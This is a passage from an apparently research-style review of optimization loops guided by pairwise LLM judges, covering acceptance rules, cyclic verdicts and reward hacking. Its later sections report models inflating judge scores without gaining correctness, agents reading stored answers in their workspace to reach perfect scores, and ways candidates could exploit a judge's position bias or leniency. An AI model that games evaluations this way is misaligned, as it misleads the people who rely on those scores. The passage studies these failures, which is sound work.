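In one experiment on GSM8K, the models answered with some randomness and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the independent check found that 72 to 100 percent of them brought no improvement. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 3.1 points, but with a standard deviation of 7.0 across only three runs. The largest model lost no accuracy.

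ZayxShawn's proposed alternative treats each comparison as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and counts only questions that exactly one version answers correctly. Each such question multiplies the stake by 1.5 if the challenger is right and by 0.5 if the incumbent is. The loop accepts the challenger once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the challenger is no better than the incumbent, the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching 20, no matter when the loop stops. This limit applies to each challenger separately, so a run with 100 such challengers could still accept about five.

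With this rule, the loops accepted fewer than one change per run and stayed close to their starting accuracy. In another experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. The betting rule accepted that repair and nothing else. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy by 74 points with little variation between runs, while greedy acceptance raised it by 54 points with large variation. When the planted fault was milder, the betting rule's caution led to a smaller gain than greedy acceptance, 14 points compared with 18.

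Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their own exploratory runs, where loops with 16 questions lost 5.4 points on Banking77. The decline did not recur in the pre-registered study, where the loss was 0.6 points and four of the eight runs lost accuracy. Both substantial losses were measured over three runs each. A t-test on the published mean and standard deviation for the 4.9-point loss gives a p-value of about 0.10.

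The two studies also differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. ZayxShawn's clearest loss came with a smaller model than any Hu and Tang tested. Hu and Tang's loops scored each instruction once and stored the result, so an instruction that scored well by luck stayed hard to beat, and with 16 questions the loops accepted only about two changes per run. ZayxShawn's models gave different answers each time. If that loop rescored the current instruction every round, a lucky score would not have lasted, which could explain why it accepted so many more changes.

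## When do cycles in the verdicts send a loop in circles or downhill?

Cyclic verdicts can keep a hill-climbing loop switching versions forever, and can lead it to a version worse than its starting point on every criterion the judge applies. Both results come from the mathematics of voting and games, and none of the experiments described so far has shown either in a loop run by an LLM judge. The risk is greatest when the judge's cyclic preferences are stable, the versions are nearly equal in quality, and the loop compares each challenger only with the current incumbent.

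### The loop as a walk along arrows

Each possible version can be drawn as a point, with an arrow from it to every version that beats it. We assume for now that the judge is noise-free and always names a winner. Each time the loop accepts a challenger, it moves along one arrow. A Condorcet winner beats every other version, so no arrow leads away from it and the loop stops if it gets there.

If there is no Condorcet winner (a version that beats every other one head to head), each version loses to at least one other. If the proposer always eventually finds a version that beats the incumbent, the loop never stops. If there are also finitely many versions, the loop must eventually return to one it has left.

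If the proposer keeps offering every version, the loop ends up inside the top cycle, which is the smallest set of versions whose members all beat everything outside the set. The loop enters as soon as the proposer offers a member, and it can't leave because nothing outside beats a member. If there is a Condorcet winner, the top cycle contains only that version. Otherwise it has at least three members, and a chain of arrows leads from each member to every other.

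A Condorcet winner is unlikely when many versions are equally good. Suppose there are ten such versions and the judge's verdict on each pair is random but fixed. The chance that one of them beats the other nine is 10/2⁹, or about 2 percent. Even when a Condorcet winner exists, a proposer that offers only small edits may leave the loop circling among a few versions far from it.

Being in the top cycle is weak evidence of quality, because one upset can bring in a very bad version. In the earlier example, where the judge compares seven candidates correctly except that it prefers the worst to the best, all seven are in the top cycle. But a loop doesn't spend equal time on each member. If the proposer picks one of the other six at random each turn, the loop holds the best version 45 percent of the time and the worst 9 percent.

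A noisy judge makes a loop revisit old versions even without cyclic preferences. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds and the proposer picks at random from a fixed set of versions. In the long run, the share of time the loop holds each version is proportional to that version's strength α, and the loop moves from x to y exactly as often as from y to x. Cyclic preferences make the loop go around more often in one direction than the other. With the log-odds used earlier (1.0 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and 0.4 for C over A), the loop holds A 40 percent of the time, B 32 percent and C 29 percent. Every 16 turns, it completes about one more lap from A to C to B and back to A than in the opposite direction.

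### Three approved steps to a worse version

A loop can also go downhill without noise. Suppose a judge compares versions on three criteria and picks the one that wins on at least two. The loop starts at the first version in the table, and the proposer offers the others in order.

| Version | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Total | Wins over the previous version on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
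| Start | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | |
| First edit | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 | accuracy, completeness |
| Second edit | 8 | 3 | 3 | 14 | accuracy, clarity |
| Third edit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | completeness, clarity |

The judge approves an edit if it improves more criteria than it worsens, however large the changes are. Each edit gains 1 point on two of the three criteria and loses 4 on the other, so the judge approves every one. The criterion that loses points changes from edit to edit, so the last version is worse than the first on all three. A judge that added up the scores would reject every edit, because each lowers the total by 2 points.

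The starting version would beat the last one on all three criteria, which closes the cycle. But a loop that has discarded the starting version makes that comparison only if the proposer happens to recreate that version. New edits can instead lower the scores further, as when the same kinds of trade lead from (4,4,4) to (5,5,0), then (6,1,1), then (2,2,2).

If the proposer could produce any combination of scores, three approved edits could turn any version into any other. The first edit slightly raises accuracy and completeness but cuts clarity far below the target's. The second slightly raises accuracy and clarity, leaving clarity still below the target's, and cuts completeness below the target's. The third edit produces the target version, which wins on completeness and clarity, however low its accuracy is.

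Cyclic preferences make the descent possible, but the proposer must also offer each worse version while the loop holds one that it beats. If the proposer instead picks at random among the four versions in the table, the loop holds (7,7,2) for 40 percent of the turns, (6,6,6) for 30 percent, (8,3,3) for 20 percent and (4,4,4) for 10 percent.

It isn't known whether LLM judges count criteria in this way. For open-ended questions, Wu and colleagues have their judge compare answers on accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity, but a list of criteria doesn't determine how the model combines them. A model that weighs them on one scale would not produce these cycles.

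### McKelvey's theorem on majority voting

Political scientists have studied the same problem with voters in place of criteria. The best-known result comes from McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*. Policies are points in a space with at least two dimensions, and each voter prefers whichever policy is closer to their ideal point. Unless some policy is unbeaten, which almost never happens in such a space, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain the conditions for this result in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*.

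McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to all voters with continuous utilities, as long as no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Someone who controls which votes take place can then reach virtually any point, "even Pareto dominated points". A policy is Pareto dominated if some other policy is better for every voter, just as (6,6,6) is better than (4,4,4) on every criterion.

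An LLM judge may not meet the conditions of McKelvey's theorem. It may combine its criteria into a single score, or let accuracy settle most comparisons. The theorem also assumes a continuous space of options and voters who respond to the smallest difference, but a proposer can make only certain edits and a judge may not notice tiny changes. Even where the conditions hold, the theorem shows that a path exists, not that a loop will find it. In McKelvey's account, the person who sets the agenda knows every voter's preferences and chooses the path deliberately, whereas a loop's proposer is usually trying to improve the system.

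Feld and colleagues show that even a deliberate agenda setter has trouble leading voters away from the centre. In two dimensions, a median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line, and its centre marks the middle of the electorate. If the yolk has radius r, a policy always loses to one that is more than 2r closer to the centre. Each vote can therefore move the outcome at most 2r farther from the centre, but two votes are enough to reach any policy closer to the centre than the current one.

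Limiting the size of each step makes outward movement even harder. Feld and colleagues give an example in which r is 1 and no proposal may lie more than 6 units from the current policy. When the current policy is 2 units from the centre, one vote can move the outcome outward by the full 2 units. At a distance of 10 units, one vote can move it outward by at most 0.58, and at 30 by at most 0.20. Without the limit, the fastest way outward is to jump back and forth across the whole space, which a loop that makes small edits can't do.

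*Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences* (Feld and Grofman, 1990) applies the same geometry to one person who decides by an internal majority vote among several viewpoints. This is close to a judge that counts how many criteria favour each option. Such a person can have cyclic preferences, but only among certain options. For example, three options at the corners of an equilateral triangle can form a cycle only if the triangle's centre lies within 2r of the person's own centre, where r now measures how far apart the viewpoints' preferences are. Feld and Grofman expect r to be small, so that most choices are transitive.

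These limits depend on each criterion having an ideal point. That is plausible for length or hedging, since an answer can have too much or too little of either, but not for accuracy, since an answer can't be too accurate. In the four-version example, more is always better on every criterion, so there is no centre to pull the loop back. Even where there is one, it is the middle of the judge's criteria, which may not be where true quality is highest.

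### Circling through small changes

The disc game, an example from Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, shows how a loop can circle through a series of small improvements. Each version v is a point (v₁, v₂) in a disc centred on zero. The result of comparing v with w is

φ(v,w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

and v wins if φ is positive. Geometrically, one version beats another if it lies less than half a turn clockwise from it.

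Suppose each edit moves the incumbent 10 degrees around the edge of the disc, and the judge accepts only the clockwise edits. After 36 accepted edits, the incumbent is back where it started, although every version beat the one before. No progress was possible, because every version breaks even on average against all the versions in the disc.

The circling is hard to notice from inside the loop. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) shows that a disc game is either fully transitive or fully cyclic, depending on where the points lie. Versions within half a turn of one another can be ranked perfectly, so for its first 17 accepted edits, the loop would hold a version that beats all its predecessors. The starting version would beat the incumbent only from the 19th edit onward.

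A loop that makes small edits circles slowly when its judge is noisy. If φ is the log-odds of a win and the disc has radius 1, a clockwise edit of 10 degrees wins 54 percent of the time. If half of the proposals go clockwise and the judge gives one verdict on each, a full lap takes about 830 turns on average. In 20 turns, the cyclic preference moves the loop by about one edit, while chance typically moves it by about three. If every question had the same cyclic preference, deciding each comparison by a majority over 100 questions would shorten the lap to about 120 turns, because the larger sample reduces noise without weakening that preference.

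Balduzzi and colleagues compared training methods on two games that are highly cyclic because players must divide limited resources between several contests. In self-play, which resembles a hill-climbing loop, each new agent trains to beat only the latest one. Self-play did much worse than methods that trained each agent against a population of earlier agents. The experiments are evidence that cycles can hold back a learner with no memory of past opponents, although the rules of the game, rather than an LLM judge, decided who won.

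### What replaces the best version?

When preferences are cyclic, there may be no version that beats all the others, but there is always a mixture that none of them beats more than half the time. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use this mixture as the goal when they train a language model on pairwise preferences. They treat training as a game between two policies, where a policy is a probability distribution over responses. The goal is the policy π* that does best against its toughest opponent:

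π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π beats π′)]

This policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by switching to another policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the policy is to play each move a third of the time.

In the four-version example, the equilibrium gives a third of the weight to each of (6,6,6), (7,7,2) and (8,3,3). This mixture breaks even against each of its members and beats (4,4,4) two-thirds of the time. The equilibrium therefore gives no weight to (4,4,4), which belongs to the top cycle even though it is worse than the start on every criterion. But the mixture's average total is 16, compared with 18 for (6,6,6), because the equilibrium depends only on the judge's preferences and not on true quality.

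*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls the same solution a minimax winner. If the preferences fit a single scale, the minimax winner is the best policy on that scale. If they are cyclic, a model that gives each response one score has to break the cycle arbitrarily, and a tiny difference in scores can then decide which response the trained policy always gives. In the paper's simulated control tasks with cyclic preferences, training on such scores always produced a policy that made one fixed choice, whereas the paper's method consistently found the mixture.

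Their guarantee covers the average of all the policies produced during training, not the last one. It requires a training algorithm with low regret, where regret is the difference between the algorithm's total result and that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. If the regret after T rounds is R(T), the average policy is within 2R(T)/T of a minimax winner, and this gap shrinks to zero if regret grows more slowly than T. As Munos and colleagues note, the successive policies may keep oscillating around the equilibrium. Keeping the latest policy could therefore give a poor result even though the average is good.

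Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, a method in which the last policy also converges. At each step, it improves the current policy against a blend of that policy and a fixed reference policy, such as the initial model. It also penalises distance from the reference with a weight τ. After T steps, the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how two probability distributions differ) between the policy and the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). However, the equilibrium is that of the game with the penalty included, so the result is a compromise between the judge's preferences and the reference policy.

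Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise texts and had PaLM 2 Large judge the results. A Nash-MD model whose blend included a small share of the initial model beat all 13 alternatives, winning 59 percent of the time against a model trained by self-play. Munos and colleagues caution that the experiment illustrates the method and doesn't establish its superiority. Their published win rates also contain a cycle. A conventionally trained model beat the self-play model 51.1 percent of the time, the self-play model beat another Nash-MD model 50.1 percent of the time, and that model beat the conventional one 50.1 percent of the time. Chance could easily explain margins this small.

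Later methods, including *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), also seek a policy that no other policy beats. *Direct Nash Optimization* distinguishes Swamy's guarantee, which covers the average policy, from Munos's, which covers the last policy. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the approach to diffusion models, which are mainly used to generate images.

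A plain hill-climbing loop has neither guarantee. It replaces the whole incumbent after each win, whereas these methods adjust probabilities gradually. In a symmetric three-way cycle, the loop spends a third of its time on each version, which happens to match the equilibrium. In the four-version example with random proposals, it spends 10 percent of its time on (4,4,4), which the equilibrium never uses. In both cases, the loop returns only the version it holds when it stops.

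### When would cycles do harm?

A large enough quality gap overrides a cyclic preference. In the first section's model of the verdict, with position effects and noise set to zero, a challenger that is lower on the judge's common scale wins only if the cyclic term in its favour is larger than its deficit. In the earlier example, C beat A despite being 0.4 lower on the scale because it had a cyclic advantage of 0.8. If C had been 1.0 lower, it would have lost and there would have been no cycle. An accepted edit therefore can't lower quality on this scale by more than the cyclic term for that pair, although many small losses can add up.

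This argument also implies that cycles should be rare among versions of clearly different quality. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed cycles most often among nearly equal models. They also cite research on games by Czarnecki and colleagues, which found that cycles are most common among players of middling strength and rarer among the weakest and strongest. If the same held for AI systems under an LLM judge, a loop would meet fewer cycles as it improved, but nobody has shown that this pattern holds for them.

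A strong quality term can stop a loop from circling but still let it settle on a version that isn't the best. One example is a disc game of radius 1, where φ is a log-odds, with an added true-quality term that falls by half the squared distance from a best version at the edge. The added term creates a Condorcet winner, so a loop can settle, but that winner is 0.7 units from the best version and 0.25 lower in true quality. The judge still prefers it to the best version 56 percent of the time, because quality changes very little near its peak and even a modest cyclic preference can outweigh the difference.

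Averaging over many test questions removes most cycles if the cycles differ from question to question. It did so when Xu and colleagues compared 20 models, and they suggest that the many transitive verdicts outweighed the few cyclic ones. If the cyclic term has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.8 across questions, its average over 100 independent questions would typically be about 0.08 from zero, so even a modest difference in quality would usually decide the result.

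Averaging works less well if an edit makes the same trade-off on every question. For example, a new prompt might make all the answers more complete but less clear, and then more questions would confirm the cyclic preference. A judge that reads an agent's source code has no test questions to average over.

In the four-version example, comparing the final version with the first would reveal the decline, but a loop that keeps only the current version can't make that comparison. Wu and colleagues' optimizer keeps a pool of prompts. When the pool has no Condorcet winner, meaning a prompt that beats every other, the optimizer chooses the one with the highest Copeland score, which is the number of rivals a prompt beats more often than not. In the example, (6,6,6) and (7,7,2) would tie for the highest score with two wins each, and (4,4,4) would have one. The rule shows that the designers allowed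 for cycles, but it isn't evidence that their loop encountered any.

Circling in a real loop would probably show up as features that come and go rather than as the exact return of an old text, because a language model seldom writes the same prompt or program twice. A loop might add hedging because the judge rewards caution, cut text because it rewards brevity, add detail because it rewards completeness, and then add hedging again. A fixed preference for length or hedging can't cause such reversals by itself, since it would keep pushing the feature in the same direction or hold it near a preferred level. However, noisy verdicts and a change of test questions can also cause them, so features that rise and fall would be a reason to test for a cycle but wouldn't prove that one exists.

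## When does a loop settle on changes that only exploit the judge?

A loop settles on changes that only exploit the judge when its challengers differ more in features the judge wrongly rewards than in true quality, because selection then acts mostly on those features. When a challenger wins because of such a feature, the feature stays in the incumbent and later ones add to it, whereas random error changes with every verdict. In one experiment, the share of answers that a judge passed rose from 72 to 94 percent while only about 20 percent of the answers were correct. True quality can even fall if the edits the judge favors tend to make the system worse.

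Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure.

### How selection divides between quality and quirks

Suppose the proposer offers K challengers each turn, and the loop keeps the one with the highest score

z = q + h + noise

where q is true quality and h is the effect of judge quirks. If all three parts are normally distributed, the winner's score is on average κ · sd(z) above the mean challenger's. Here sd(z) is the standard deviation of the scores and κ is again the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four challengers. Each point of score above the mean corresponds on average to cov(q,z)/var(z) points of quality, where the covariance cov(q,z) measures how far quality and score rise together. Multiplying the two gives

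expected gain in q = κ · cov(q,z) / sd(z)

and the same formula with h in place of q gives the gain in quirks.

If quality, quirks and noise are independent, with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 1, the score has a variance of 6. With four challengers, one turn adds 0.42 to quality and 1.68 to quirks. The winner's lucky error adds another 0.42 to its score, which is the winner's curse described earlier.

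The lucky error vanishes when the judge next scores the same version, but the other two gains remain. If challengers vary around each new incumbent in the same way, ten turns add 4.2 to quality and 16.8 to quirks. Offering more challengers speeds up both gains without changing the ratio between them.

In a single turn, random noise slows progress as much as quirks do, so swapping their standard deviations leaves the gain in quality at 0.42. Averaging repeated verdicts, however, reduces only the noise. With 16 independent verdicts per challenger, the gain rises to 0.69 if noise was the larger error, but only to 0.46 if quirks were.

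Gains divide between quality and quirks in the same way in a pairwise loop with one challenger per turn. A challenger that differs from the incumbent by a small Δq in quality and Δh in quirks wins with probability of about 1/2 + (Δq + Δh)/4. If these differences average zero across proposals, the expected gain per turn is (var(Δq) + cov(Δq,Δh))/4 in quality and (var(Δh) + cov(Δq,Δh))/4 in quirks. If the two differences are uncorrelated and Δh has twice the standard deviation of Δq, quirks grow four times as fast as quality, as before.

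An error that is the same for every candidate does no harm. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly notes that, in training, a fixed bias shifts the curve of a judge's scores up or down but cannot make true quality fall while the judge's score rises. A judge that overrates everything by two points is therefore safer in a loop than one that overrates only confident answers by half a point.

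A loop also stops selecting for a quirk once every challenger has it. If every challenger uses a phrase the judge prefers, the phrase no longer helps one beat another, and selection shifts to whatever still varies. But the phrase stays in the incumbent. If it is part of a prompt, it affects every later answer, although developers can read the prompt and remove it.

### When true quality falls

The covariance between quality and score is var(q) + cov(q,h), so selection lowers quality when cov(q,h) is below −var(q). Higher-scoring candidates then tend to be worse, because the quirks that raise their scores go with lower quality. This can happen only if quirks vary more than quality does.

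If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and quirks have a standard deviation of 2, selection lowers quality once the correlation between them drops below −0.5. At a correlation of −0.6, the covariance of quality is −1.2 with quirks and −0.2 with the score, and the variance of the score falls to 3.6. One turn with four challengers then lowers quality by 0.11 and raises quirks by 1.52, so the judge's score keeps rising. A limit on answer length could create such a negative correlation, because every sentence of reassuring boilerplate replaces a useful one.

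In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known quirks. The judge added a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a chosen feature, such as particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a particular format. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to raise this score on two sets of tasks, and tracked the score without the bonus as a stand-in for true quality.

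The model exploited the quirk in six of the eight combinations of feature and task set. Wang and colleagues suggest the feature was too rare in the other two for the model to discover. This fits the formula, since selection cannot act on a feature that no candidate has.

In the six cases, the model exploited a quirk sooner if the quirk had often accompanied good answers early in training. On the instruction-following tasks, the model began exploiting a quirk that was slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones (odds ratio 1.09) at step 116. It didn't begin exploiting self-praise, which was much less common in successful answers (0.53), until step 478. The other task set, which consisted of health questions, showed the same order. The formula also predicts this, because a positive covariance between quality and quirks makes quirks grow faster. A loop may therefore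 first overuse a feature that was initially a fair sign of quality.

Self-praise also reduced performance the most on the instruction-following tasks. The original model scored 31.7 on a benchmark of these tasks, and training without a bonus raised this to 33.3. The three models that exploited a quirk scored between 23.7 (self-praise) and 27.3. On health questions, two of these three models still beat the original, but all three scored below the model trained without a bonus. Six cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the measure of success was another LLM judge's score. The experiment also changed the model's parameters, whereas the loops described so far mostly edit prompts or code.

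### Cases from working loops

Wahi reports four further failures from loops that edited agents' prompts. Only one of them came from the judge's preferences.

| What happened | Source of the error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An edit filled the agent's explanations with the judge's favoured vocabulary | Judge | Pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, with no gain in detecting defects |
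| A contract with missing tax clauses was labelled compliant | Reference labels | The loop deleted correct tax rules from the prompt |
| Agents found stored answers in their workspace | Test environment | They scored 100 percent on 47 contract cases, against 68.1 percent without access |
| An edit changed the format of correct answers | Scoring software | The software crashed or scored the edit at zero |

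In the first case, the judge compared the agent's explanation of a contract defect with a human reviewer's. The judge gave too much weight to certain standard terms, and the optimizer, without being told about this preference, began adding a preamble full of those terms to every explanation.

The size of the jump is uncertain. The largest compliance suite had 19 cases. If both figures come from a single suite, they cover different numbers of cases, because 23.1 percent fits only 3 of 13, while 80.0 percent requires a multiple of five. The starting rate may also have been too low. Wahi describes the same kind of judge rejecting a sound explanation because it lacked a standard phrase, so some of the new passes may be for reasoning that was already correct. Whether or not they were, the higher score did not reflect a better agent.

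The deleted tax rules show how a loop can turn one wrong label into a lasting fault. The software that imported reviewers' decisions marked a contract as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing from its record, even if the reviewer had described a violation. When the agent correctly reported the missing tax clauses, the judge followed the label and counted this as an error. The optimizer then removed the rules that had led the agent to the right answer. A more consistent judge would not have prevented this, because it would have followed the wrong label more reliably.

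The format error instead made the loop reject a sound edit. Like Wahi's judge-tuning results, these are single measurements from one model family, so they show that such failures happen in practice, but not how often.

### Judge scores and outside measures over successive rounds

In self-refinement, a model repeatedly revises its own output using a judge's feedback. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that scores can rise in this process without the output improving. In the study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrote 23 college application essays five times. The same model acted as author and judge, and three human annotators scored each version using the judge's criteria.

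With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the humans' scores, which fell in the last round. Human and judge scores kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4's scores were inflated too, but the annotators also rated its later essays higher.

The inflation came mostly from the conversation that the author and judge shared. When the same GPT-3.5 judge scored each essay without seeing the earlier exchange, its scores stayed close to the humans'. The gap between judge and human scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier versions. If features of the text itself had fooled the judge, they should have done so in both cases. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a judge's standards can drift during a conversation than that essays accumulate features that fool the judge. It also involved no selection,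 since every rewrite replaced the previous one.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports an error that did accumulate in the answers. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school math problems and judged them without seeing the correct solutions. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over the ones it had rejected, and repeated the cycle once. On 1,319 held-out problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6 to 93.8 percent, while the share of correct answers went from 20.9 to 20.2 percent.

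The answers themselves had become more convincing. Zhou froze the original judge and gave it wrong answers from before and after training on a smaller set of problems. It accepted 65 percent of the earlier answers and 89 percent of the later ones. Models from other families also accepted more of the later wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate rose from 48 to 57 percent, and Gemma-3-12B's rose from 76 to 92 percent. The accepted wrong answers became shorter on average, so length does not explain the increase.

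Training also made the judge much worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. At first it accepted correct answers 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but by the end the difference was only 6 points. A judge that works well on ordinary answers can therefore fail on answers that a loop has selected because the judge accepts them.

The judge appears to be the cause. In a control run, Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead of the judge's approval, and accuracy rose by 3 points while the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. Selection without training produced a similar failure in code. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and chose among them as judge. Choosing from all 16 instead of taking a single program widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the actual pass rate on hidden tests from 20 to 59 points, while the actual pass rate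 rose from 27 to 29 percent.

Zhou's mathematics experiment favoured this failure because the model had to answer without reasoning step by step, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers to polish. No inflation occurred in a test of factual questions, where accuracy was already 89 percent and the pass rate could exceed it by at most 11 points. When Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with a Gemma model, three of five runs showed inflation, so the outcome also depended on chance.

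Judge-guided revision can also lower quality without clear evidence of exploitation. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert pictures of tables into HTML and then revise each result seven times using a judge's feedback. A fixed formula scored each version from 0 to 1 against a reference table. On 476 financial tables, the average score fell from 0.792 to 0.772. On 272 tables from more varied documents, it barely changed.

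In Kim's loop, asking for improvements to an already good table was enough to damage it. In the 99 tables available for comparison, the decline was the same size with or without feedback. The judge was also too imprecise to identify the better versions reliably. It gave equal scores to 49 percent of pairs of different versions of the financial tables and 38 percent of pairs for the other tables. Choosing the highest-scoring version was worse on average than keeping the first version of the financial tables, and recovered less than 30 percent of the possible gain on the other tables.

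Some of the judge's errors had a consistent direction. In one example, the first version placed a section label in an ordinary cell, as the reference did, but the judge called for a merged heading and the model switched to one. Kim notes that this is partly a conflict between formatting conventions, and that the fixed formula does not measure how useful a table is to a person.

### How candidates can exploit order and wording

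A loop can exploit position bias if a candidate can influence where its answers appear. Suppose the software lists shorter answers first and the judge favours the first position. An edit that shortens the answers then moves them toward that position, so the loop selects for brevity even if length itself doesn't affect the judge's verdicts. Randomizing the order prevents this because length no longer affects position.

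Even when the order is random, a candidate can influence how much position affects the verdict. Suppose a challenger is worse by 1.0 in log-odds. If the judge has no position bias, the challenger wins 27 percent of the time. If the challenger's text is so hard to compare that the position term rises to 3.0, it wins 88 percent of the time when it comes first and 2 percent when it comes second, or 45 percent on average. A worse challenger can survive more often by making the comparison less informative, although under random order this alone cannot raise its win rate above 50 percent. This calculation follows from the model of the verdict, and none of the experiments above tested whether a loop learns to do this.

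A loop can exploit wording effects in the same way if a candidate's text changes how the judge applies its instructions. In Zhou's code experiment, Llama and Mistral judges were too harsh on 1,920 programs under a strict prompt but heavily overrated the same programs under a lenient one. A candidate that made the judge read its instructions more leniently would gain a similar advantage, and a loop could keep that candidate even if nobody designed it to have this effect.

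Superficial edits can raise a judge's score. *Review Arcade* (2026) used a language model to revise scientific papers based on an LLM reviewer's scores, and the overall score rose for 36 percent of papers. No human reviewers compared the versions, so it is unclear how many of these papers became easier to read and how many only suited the LLM reviewer better. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that LLM reviewers are also vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

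### Why consistency does not prevent exploitation

A judge can be consistent because it makes the same mistake every time. Wahi's code judge identified that a software library silently discarded every error, but described this as good defensive programming. Prompting it to read more carefully would not help, since it had already detected the flaw and misclassified it as a strength. A loop that uses such a judge could add the same flaw to one program after another.

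A more accurate judge gives a model fewer errors to exploit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to meet lists of criteria for medical and scientific answers. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly counted as met and measured the share that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on scientific ones. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not increase.

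Even with the stronger judge, higher scores did not always mean better answers. Frontier models preferred the trained model's answers when they judged by the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers when they judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. These verdicts also come from LLMs and may have quirks, but they suggest that a loop can exploit gaps in the criteria even when the judge applies them correctly.

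Replacing the judge with a test doesn't remove this problem if the test is incomplete. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study of agents that repeatedly optimized code and measured each version by running it. The measured score rose without any gain on the real task in 73.8 percent of attempts to speed up GPU programs and 46.8 percent of attempts to improve algorithms.

Perfect consistency can even speed up exploitation. If the judge in the earlier calculation had no noise, each turn would add 1.84 to quirks instead of 1.68, and 0.46 to quality instead of 0.42. Where quality and quirks are correlated at −0.6, quality would fall by 0.13 per turn instead of 0.11.

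## How have loops guided by pairwise LLM judges performed?

Loops guided by pairwise LLM judges have usually improved the systems they started with, but the judge accounts for only part of the improvement. In one comparison, a search without a judge raised a coding agent's score on a programming benchmark from 14.2 to 29.8 percent, and a search with a judge raised it to 35.1 percent. The judges helped most in ranking versions that clearly differed in quality. They were much less reliable when versions were of similar quality and on tasks they could barely do themselves.

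The evidence comes mainly from three systems introduced earlier: Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization (SPO), the Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO) and SIFT.

| System | What the judge reads | Whom a new version faces | What decides the final choice | Real test results in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Answers to three questions | The incumbent only | The latest winner | No |
| PDO | Answers to one question per duel | Rivals whose duels would be most informative | Copeland score | No |
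| SIFT | Source code of two agents | Up to ten leading agents | Measured accuracy | Yes |

### SPO: one incumbent against one challenger

Xiang and colleagues ran SPO for ten turns on each of five benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the new prompts, while GPT-4o-mini answered the questions and judged the answers. The starting prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, averaged 63.8 points, and the final prompts averaged about 67. OPRO, an optimizer that scores prompts against correct answers, reached 66.6 at thirty times the cost.

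Most of the individual gains were small. On a 150-question test of pronoun resolution, accuracy rose from 77.8 to 82.0 percent, or about six more correct answers. The largest gain, from 89.7 to 97.2 percent, came on a navigation task that involves determining whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point. These figures are averages over three runs, without margins of error.

One published run on the navigation task includes every prompt and verdict. The judge rejected the first three challengers, then accepted one that told the model to detail each movement and update its position. It accepted four of the remaining six, which mostly reworded the same advice. Tossing a coin would also accept five of ten challengers on average. The record doesn't include each prompt's accuracy, so we can't tell whether the later changes improved anything.

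Using more than three questions per turn did not help, and sometimes made results worse. SPO's judge reads all the answers in one prompt, so extra questions lengthen the prompt without adding verdicts. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt makes the judge less accurate. The earlier calculation that more questions make a loop more reliable does not apply here, because it assumed a separate verdict on each question.

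A stronger judge did not help SPO either. On the navigation task, prompts chosen by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower than prompts chosen by GPT-4o-mini with all three models that answered the questions. When Claude 3 Haiku answered, the scores were 68.2 and 82.0. However, a second table gives 89.7 instead of 82.0 for what should be the same combination of models. Either the results vary a lot between runs or one of the tables is mislabelled.

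### PDO: choosing which duels to hold

PDO spends its comparisons where the outcome is still uncertain. On the reasoning tasks that Wu and colleagues tested, it worked as follows:

1. An LLM writes 20 prompts.
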